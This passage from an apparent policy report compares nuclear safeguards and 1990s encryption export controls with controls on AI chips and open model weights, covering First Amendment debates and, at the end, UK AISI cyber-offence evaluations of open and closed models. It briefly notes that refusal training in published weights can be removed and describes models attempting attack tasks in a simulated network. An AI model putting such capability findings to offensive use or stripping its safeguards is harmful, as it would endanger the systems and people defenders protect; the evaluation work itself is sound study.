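President Truman put Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, in charge of the negotiations. Baruch's proposal, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the Department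 of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The UN's atomic commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946), but within weeks the plan had no chance of taking effect.

The Baruch Plan may never have had a chance. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. But the American terms were also hard to accept. Countries without the bomb had to admit inspectors and stop their own projects, while the United States kept its arsenal for an unspecified period. Any country that leads in AI would face the same difficulty if it proposed limits to a country that was catching up.

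According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), prospectors had found far more uranium by the 1950s than planners expected, so owning every mine was no longer practical. The IAEA, founded in 1957, got the smaller job of checking what states did with their material. Control survived because enriching uranium and making plutonium were still difficult.

### How inspectors count it

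Inspectors start with a stock-take. For one area of a plant over one period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left, but staff find only 89:

(100 + 20 − 30) − 89 = 1 kg

The missing kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity. A thief may have it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may have been slightly off. The IAEA publishes the measurement error it expects from each type of plant, as a standard deviation. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the error is 1%, or about 1 kg on roughly 100 kg, so a gap of this size would often appear even if nobody had stolen anything. For enrichment plants it is 0.2%, or about 0.2 kg on the same amount, so a 1 kg gap would be five times the expected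 error and would need explaining.

At a big plant, even a small percentage error can be a lot of material. A 1% error at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and check stocks between the main counts. They need to look more often at material that a thief could use sooner. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months with low-enriched uranium.

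A stock-take also misses anything a state has not declared. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered secret nuclear work, most famously in Iraq. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for hidden sites.

Now consider the same calculation for a file of weights. A company starts the month with one copy, records no copies coming in or going out, and finds one copy at the end:

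(1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because a stolen kilogram of uranium is no longer in the vault. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing even if a thief had made fifty copies. More precise measurement can't fix this.

The company can watch for copying instead, for example by monitoring its network for outgoing transfers of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3. This works only while the company controls every machine that holds a copy. Model weights also have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. Someone who steals 2 kg of plutonium has too little for a bomb and has to steal again, but one complete copy of a model is enough for any number of users.

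### Designs leak

Governments guard the material partly because they have had less success guarding the designs. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published records of the project, which was called the Nth Country Experiment after whichever country would be next to get the bomb. The physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions wouldn't give them hints.

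They finished a plutonium design in about three years. One of them, David Dobson, recalled a supervisor telling the team that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Making the plutonium would have been much harder. The laboratory estimated that to produce 50 kg, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

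The experiment does not show that anyone could build a bomb from library books. Nobody built the bomb, and its three designers were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Their supervisor, James Frank, argued that knowledge and understanding are much harder to pass on than blueprints. Building a weapon takes machining and electronics skills that people learn mostly by practice. Secrecy can also delay a bomb project somewhat. Acheson's committee estimated in 1946 that the information needed to explain its plan might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year project.

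In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone works it out, even without access to classified documents. The judge issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and replaced it with a longer injunction later that month (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). While the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

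Independent experts said Morland's article contained no real secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb needs a smaller nuclear explosion to set it off, so a reader would still have needed fissile material to build one.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply this law to AI. The government objected that Morland had combined public facts in a way nobody had published before, and a capable model might do the same. Zhang and Henderson argue that if someone could extract a bomb design from published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. With a closed model, where the developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people have models that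 can reconstruct it, and suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, which for a bomb means obtaining the material.

Muth, in *Open-Source Nukes*, would go further and publish tested designs for low-yield weapons. He argues that scarce material is the real protection, and that secrecy pushes states into dangerous experiments. He admits that this is a minority view. But according to the Wilson Center, the CIA learned that China had given Pakistan weapon design information, and such help can save a country years of trial and error. The history supports guarding the material first, but it does not show that designs are harmless.

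### Which part of AI is the uranium?

The closest counterpart to fissile material in AI is the advanced chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a frontier model already took thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders might be able to detect it. Officials could count chips and block their sale, which they couldn't do with ideas. Very few companies could make them. ASML in the Netherlands was the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of them. But Sastry and colleagues also warned that someone could train a small, specialised model for a dangerous purpose with few chips, and that better methods would let everyone do more with the chips they had.

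Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang drew the nuclear parallel more fully in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips as they track fissile material, and to keep the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and hostile states. Their plan also includes a form of deterrence. They expect states to discourage rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, much as nuclear states discourage attack by threatening to retaliate.

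An inspector could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel rods. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships out 500 and finds 11,400 at the end, 100 are missing, and measurement error can't be the reason. But the number of chips needed to train a dangerous capability keeps changing, whereas the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium depends mainly on physics and should still be about right in fifty years. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to train today and that better methods halve the number every year. After five years it takes about 310, and someone could train it without falling under a rule that applies only to clusters of 10,000 chips.

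Unlike uranium, chips can also be used remotely. Uranium in a Canadian reactor doesn't help a bomb-maker in another country, but a chip in Canada can train a model for anyone in the world who rents it, and can then be rented to someone else. By the 1946 test, advanced chips are like uranium for training frontier models, but for training a model of any fixed level of ability, they become more like clay every year.

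Model weights are partly like a bomb design and partly like a finished bomb. Like a design, they are information and can leak in the same way. But turning a design into a weapon takes skilled engineers, whereas someone who understands nothing about a model can use it. In that respect, weights are more like a finished bomb that its owner can copy for free. Unlike a finished bomb, they need hardware to run. The 16 chips that can run Kimi K3 cost about half a million dollars at early-2025 prices, and less to rent. By comparison, Livermore allowed $60 million for a reactor and plants in the 1960s, or roughly $600 million today.

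Publishing model weights weakens chip controls, which have the most effect on training because training takes the most chips. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone else can skip training. A government might deny a hostile group the thousands of chips it would need to train a frontier model, but the group could still download one and run it on sixteen chips. Anyone who relies on chip controls to contain dangerous capabilities therefore has to care about published weights too.

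Critics of the nuclear comparison reject the goal of keeping powerful models in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that such limits are very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build the models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that relying on a few tightly held models makes society more fragile, since a failure in one of them affects everyone. They would focus on defences instead. Toner, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), argues that once one developer reaches a new level of ability, others will reach it more cheaply, so she would use the time before they do to prepare.

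These objections are strong against any plan to deny people a capability forever, but weaker against a plan to delay it, because a delay has some value if defenders use it. That value depends on how long the delay lasts.

### The six properties compared

The table applies the six questions from the first section to fissile material, chips and published weights.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Published weights |
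|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Every kilogram needs more uranium and more processing | Every chip needs time in a leading-edge factory | Almost nothing |
| Scarce inputs | Enrichment and reprocessing plants; ore is fairly common | Chipmaking machines from very few suppliers | Chips to run them, which users can rent |
| Detection | Radiation, stray particles, large plants | Large clusters are visible; single chips are easy to smuggle | Close to impossible on private machines |
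| Worst single use | The destruction of a city | Depends on the model | Disputed; possibly many deaths |
| Defence | Very little once a bomb goes off | Depends on the model | Good against some misuse, slow or missing against other kinds |
| Reversal | Difficult, but governments have done it | Officials can seize chips, and chips wear out | None |

People compare weights to uranium mainly because of the harm a single use could do, which is also where the evidence for the two differs most. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Nobody has used a model, open or closed, to do anything comparable. People fear what someone might do with a future model, above all in biology, where one attack could kill more people than one bomb. If future models do help with such an attack, the comparison fits on the property that matters most. But people who call weights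 uranium are assuming that models will give that help, which is still disputed.

The spread of model weights is also hard to reverse, like that of enriched uranium, and weights are even harder to recover. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, about 18,000 significant quantities, and American power stations burned it as fuel. No government could destroy every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. A model loses its advantage as newer ones appear, but it can still do everything it could do on the day of its release.

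The six questions don't cover how much of the use is peaceful, which matters here. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, mainly in research reactors and in making medical isotopes. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to no more than 5%, so a government can lock up the dangerous material without disrupting the electricity supply. People use open-weight models for programming, translation, research and much else. The same file could help a hospital or a criminal, and locking it up would take it away from both.

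Barnard and colleagues hoped to get around this problem by "denaturing" fissile material, which meant mixing in something that made it unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. Three months later, Baruch warned that the public was overestimating how much safety this provided. Developers attempt something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it. Whether this works depends on how hard the refusals are to remove.

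The comparison also depends on enrichment. People guard 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium far more closely than a truckload of ore, and the IAEA's 20% enrichment line gives inspectors a way to tell the two categories apart. If the comparison applies to weights at all, it applies only to the most capable models. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 20% line, and any line based on training compute would go out of date as methods improved.

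### What nuclear control has achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Wilson Center reports that State Department analysts early on thought West Germany and even Sweden were likely to build the bomb. The outcome has been much better than well-informed people expected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

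Controls on nuclear material are only part of the reason so few states have the bomb. West Germany and Sweden had the engineers and money to build one, but West Germany had American protection, and Sweden decided after a long public argument that it was safer without one. Other governments gave up because of pressure from allies, the expense or the fear of provoking a neighbour. Nobody knows how many states would have the bomb if uranium were easy to enrich but the politics were the same. Guarding chips or weights may not work as well for AI without similar reasons for restraint.

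Enrichment technology also leaked despite the controls. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and supplier details back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and within months Libya had given up its programme and handed over a bomb design. Swiss investigators later found more designs on network members' computers. The Swiss government destroyed those files, but it could not know whether anyone had other copies, because electronic designs can spread without a shipment to intercept.

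Another complaint is that the system protects the states that already had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. Every other member must go without nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful technology and commits its members to pursue disarmament in good faith. The five still own nearly all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. They also face lighter inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for those five covered only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. India never joined the treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

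Even so, more than 180 states without the bomb have accepted this bargain. One likely reason is that it also binds their neighbours, and a country can be safer in an unfair system than in a region where every state has the bomb. These states would give up more in a similar bargain over AI. A country without nuclear weapons can still buy reactor fuel and generate electricity. But without the weights of advanced models, its hospitals, schools and businesses would depend on an AI service that a foreign company or government could withdraw.

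## What does the fight over controls on cryptography show?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 20th century, its main users were armies and spies. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country, but it largely gave up in 2000. Supporters of open-weight models often cite this as a precedent. In some ways encryption software is more like model weights than the printing press or the bomb is, because an encryption program is a file that anyone can copy, and officials wanted people to get a licence before publishing it.

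### Software on the munitions list

The State Department licensed weapons exports, and its munitions list included encryption software. One of its officials, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), explained that the spread of such products would help foreign targets hide information from American intelligence.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones). Someone without the key can try every possible key, which takes longer with each extra bit. From 1992 companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if their keys had no more than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Programmers called the weaker kind "export-grade". In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, recovered a 40-bit Netscape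 key in eight days, mostly with idle workstations.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, had already given people stronger encryption. Early in 1991 a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann hurried to finish an email encryption program called PGP, for "Pretty Good Privacy", and released it free that June. Friends put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. The first version used a cipher of his own design that turned out to be weak. Programmers in several countries helped him write the next version, which came out in 1992 with a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland.

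In 1993 US Customs began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, on the theory that putting PGP on the internet amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or saying why. The Ninth Circuit cites a sworn statement from someone else, whom the State Department found in violation for posting an encryption program.

### The Clipper chip

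The Clinton administration also tried to shape the encryption Americans used within the country. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed its secret cipher, which used 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key, so neither could listen alone.

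Each call had a new session key. Before a call began, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the session key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum (a short number calculated from the other data to detect changes). Police could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for the halves of that chip's key, and decrypt the session key. To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip was designed to work only if the checksum was correct.

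Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. Sixteen bits allow only 2^16, or 65,536, values, so a block of random data has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could keep generating random blocks until the chip accepted one. On the card Blaze tested, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so the average time to success was

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

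The user could then use the NSA's cipher at full strength, and the block of data left for police was useless to them. Forty-two minutes is too long to wait for a phone call but acceptable for a stored file, and several devices working together could shorten it. The flaw embarrassed the government, but public distrust and very low demand probably did more to end the chip.

### A program in a book

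Under the export rules, a printed listing of an encryption program could go abroad freely, but the same text on a floppy disk needed a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that scanners could recognise easily. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version, which ran to more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe bought the volumes, scanned them, corrected the errors and put a working program online. The government had anticipated this and, according to the Ninth Circuit, had reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan.

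### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed another oddity in the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn any input into a short output that nobody can practically reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that would turn almost any such function into an encryption system. It filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one. Bernstein meant it partly as science and partly to show that the rules were absurd. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the program, a plain-English version of it and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

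He won in the district court and then, on 6 May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers' source code was speech because they wrote it for one another to read and used it to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts permit only under strict conditions. The export rules let officials refuse a licence whenever export might harm "national security and foreign policy interests", and gave no more specific guidance. Officials had to decide within 90 days, but they could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

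The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that a computer can't run source code until another program has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor carries out. They also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could strip code of its protection as speech. But they wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who exported encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it, so publishing it was more like conduct than speech.

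Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export it in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

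By then the rules had changed. In 1996 President Clinton had moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce still required licences but let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell consumer products with keys of any length in most countries after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

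Court cases and software companies losing foreign sales both put pressure on officials, but the government never lost a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein* before more judges and withdrew the 1999 opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court sent the case back in April 2000 because of the new rules. Bernstein objected that the rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without a precedent to replace the withdrawn opinion.

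### The bill that arrived in 2015

Software still supported export-grade encryption after the law that required it had ended. Web servers and browsers had to agree on a type of encryption at the start of each connection, and programmers had left the weak options in place so that old foreign browsers could still connect. Fifteen years later, many servers still accepted those options.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. Suppose a woman connects to her bank from a café whose network an attacker controls. Her browser asks for strong encryption, but the attacker changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind, and the bank's server replies with a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys work differently from the keys described above, and a 512-bit one is weak. Breaking it requires finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it.) Her browser should reject the weak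 key, which it didn't ask for, but accepts it because of a bug in several widely used programs. Factoring such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for days or weeks, so an attacker could factor it in advance and then read or alter traffic.

More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted would offer such a key, including the one for the NSA's public website.

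The Logjam flaw, disclosed that May, worked similarly against Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, and after about a week of computing on it, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself, so a browser that followed the rules exactly could still be attacked.

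Nobody knows how many people were robbed or spied on through these two flaws, which browser makers fixed quickly. But the government had meant its controls to weaken foreigners' encryption, and two decades later they had also exposed American banks and agencies.

### Why more encryption favoured the defender

Encryption suits wide distribution because of how the attacker's work grows. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and on average someone who tries them all finds the right one halfway through:

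average search time = 2^(*n* − 1) ÷ keys tried per second

The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed an average search takes

2^55 ÷ 90 billion ≈ 400,000 seconds, or about four and a half days

The machine won a public contest by finding the key in 56 hours. That was a lucky result, since it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. At the same speed, it would have found a 40-bit key in at most 12 seconds.

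A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a 56-bit key, so the search takes 2^72 times as long, or about 6 × 10^19 years. That is some four billion times the age of the universe. A billion machines, each a thousand times faster than the one built in 1998, would still need about 60 million years.

This is almost no burden for the person using the key. Seventy-two bits is nine bytes, less than the word "encryption" takes up. In AES, the cipher that replaced DES, moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key means running 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, which is about 40% more work for the user but multiplies the attacker's search by 2^128. If attackers' computers become a thousand times faster, users can cancel the gain by adding ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024.

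These figures apply only to an attacker who has to guess the key. Others can steal the key or exploit a bug in the program that uses it, and police have often read encrypted messages by taking over a suspect's phone. Still, giving everyone a good cipher does not help anyone break it, because its security depends on a secret key that each user makes. A criminal who downloads PGP can hide his own messages, but the software does not help him read anyone else's.

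### Do controls on software fail?

Critics of the encryption rules made two arguments that supporters of open weights make now. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints*, they complained that the rules kept American companies out of a growing foreign market, while criminals and terrorists could use strong programs from overseas. If that is generally true, controls on software fail and also weaken the people who obey them.

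The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. Writing encryption software took a good programmer, a computer and some published mathematics. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

The controls did better at delaying the use of strong encryption. For years, foreigners who used whatever came with their browser had 40-bit keys, and an agency that collects traffic in bulk benefits from that even if every competent spy uses PGP. It is hard to know how much of the delay was due to the rules, because most people still don't encrypt their email the way PGP does, although it has been free for 35 years and nobody needs permission to use it.

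Frontier models take more resources to make than ciphers do. Zimmermann worked largely alone, and Bernstein's idea fitted on four pages. Few developers have the chips to train a frontier model, so a government can regulate those developers before the weights exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

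Information can also stay secret for a while if only a few people can produce it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give an example from 1940, when physicists in America chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mattered to the German project, but the example shows that secrecy can delay a rival, at least when it starts before publication and the people who know the secret want to keep it.

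The encryption precedent is strong in cases like Kimi K3, which Moonshot did not want to keep secret. An American licence would not have bound a company in Beijing. The US agency NTIA, which studied open weights for the Commerce Department in 2024, warned that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not also restrict them. Far fewer developers can build these models today than there were foreign makers of encryption in 1999, so an agreement among their governments is at least imaginable, but without one a single developer can make the weights available worldwide.

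### Whom does a control weaken?

FREAK and Logjam are good evidence that deliberately weakening a defensive tool harms the people who rely on it. How far this applies to models depends on whether a model is a defensive tool.

Encryption mainly protects whoever uses it. Ransomware is the worst exception. Criminals break into a hospital's computers, encrypt the patient records with the same mathematics that protects the hospital's bank transfers, and demand money for the key. But encryption doesn't help them break in. For that they need a stolen password or a flaw in the hospital's software, and a hospital with good backups can refuse to pay.

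A capable model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, but it can also help the hospital find the flaw first. If attackers can search for encryption keys a thousand times faster, defenders can restore the old balance by making keys ten bits longer. No one has found an equivalent remedy for attackers who can find software flaws a thousand times faster. Defenders have to find the same flaws, write repairs and persuade everyone to install them, and each step takes substantial work.

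The argument about the law-abiding still applies to model weights, but less strongly. Restricting weights would affect honest users first, as the safeguards on closed models did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. But an approved defender could get a strong closed model by other means, whereas foreigners in the 1990s had no approved way to get the 128-bit version of a browser, except in special cases such as banking.

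The narrower lesson from Clipper is that a government that relies on safeguards inside AI models should expect flaws and let outsiders look for them. The NSA employed some of the best cryptographers in the world and designed the chip in secret, but still missed a flaw that Blaze, an outsider, found once he had a device to test. Outsiders can do some of this testing through a service, without having the model's weights, just as Blaze tested a chip whose cipher he was not allowed to see.

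### Are weights speech?

The free-speech argument returned in 2024, when NTIA asked for comments on open weights. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wrote more cautiously that officials might need to tailor their policies to satisfy the First Amendment.

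The courts decided less than some supporters claim. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that courts have consistently treated code as protected expression, so any rule requiring permission to publish it must pass strict scrutiny. Many laws fail that test, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. But the judges in *Bernstein* expressly left open which test applied, and the *Junger* court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. It requires an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction than that purpose needs. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

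Weights also lack the features that persuaded the judges in the 1990s. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that programmers write source code for one another to read, whereas even a skilled engineer can't learn what a model does by reading its weights. Weights are mainly instructions for a machine, closer to the object code on which the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion. He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a new padlock isn't speech, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it. Otherwise, robbing a bank would count as speech about how to rob banks.

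On his blog, Alec Muffett replied "Poppycock" to Rozenshtein and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. Protesters in the 1990s had worn shirts with an encryption program on them. A toy model would fit on a shirt, but printing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about a billion pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. Reading those pages would not teach anyone about cryptography, biology or anything else.

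The best case on the other side is in Paradis (2024), *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis, a lawyer, separates the algorithm that runs a language model, which he thinks governments can regulate fairly freely, from the weights, which he regards as data that represent a huge body of human speech. People choose that speech. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and the law already protects an editor's selection of other people's words. He argues that it does not matter that nobody can read the raw numbers, because nobody can read the pits on a music CD either. Barthold's paper for TechFreedom relies on the same protection for editors, which the Supreme Court applied to social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and extends it to developers' choices about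 a model's aims and safeguards.

The CD is a good answer to the claim that speech has to be readable, because a government that banned CDs would still be suppressing music. But a CD reproduces the song somebody put on it, whereas a model can write working attack code that no one chose, wrote or recorded. The purpose of a rule therefore seems to matter more than the nature of the file. Officials who refused a licence because a model criticised the president would be censoring ideas, and courts should treat them accordingly, but officials who refused one because the model could break into a hospital unaided would be regulating what it does. Rozenshtein similarly thinks that even if the file itself isn't speech, a restriction could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment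 Problem*, which he wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, also accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

No court has settled the question. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A January 2025 decision may help the government. In it, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, but cautioned that the ruling should be read narrowly.

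### Licensing with protections built in

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes a way to act before the courts decide whether weights are speech. He thinks the answer is unclear, and argues that any regime that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

The *Bernstein* opinion shows what such protections can look like. The court applied three requirements from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that censored films. The censor must decide on a licence within a short, fixed time. The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge. The censor must also go to court and prove its case, although judges disagree about whether this requirement covers every kind of licence. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, and the court also objected that officials had no clear standard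 to apply.

A law on model weights might list the abilities that justify a refusal, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, specify how testers should measure them, and give the agency sixty days to decide. Such rules would be worth having even if the courts decided that weights are not speech, because they would limit the secret, discretionary licensing that made the English press laws so easy to abuse.

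Deadlines are harder to apply to weights than to films, however. A censor can watch a film in two hours, while testers may need months to find out what a model can do, and people keep finding new uses after its release. In most prior-restraint cases, the main danger is that officials will wrongly silence someone, which a court can correct later by allowing publication. If a deadline expires and a dangerous model is released, a court cannot undo the release. A law could let a judge give the agency more time if the agency shows that tests have already found something serious. Developers would still face a delay, but they would know what the government was worried about and could respond before an independent judge.

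## How soon do open-weight models match closed ones, and do their safeguards last?

A government that holds back one model's weights gains time only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Defenders can do a lot with a two-year delay, but a one-month delay is hardly worth the trouble. Researchers measure this delay as the capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches its ability. Most of the careful measurements concern cyberattacks.

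### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models. AISI tested two candidates for the strongest open-weight model of the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results and compared release dates.

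The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed ten years or more in the field. The rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

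The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber ability.

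AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months from these results. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The newer range describes GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro, whose lag on the network must have been more than seven months.

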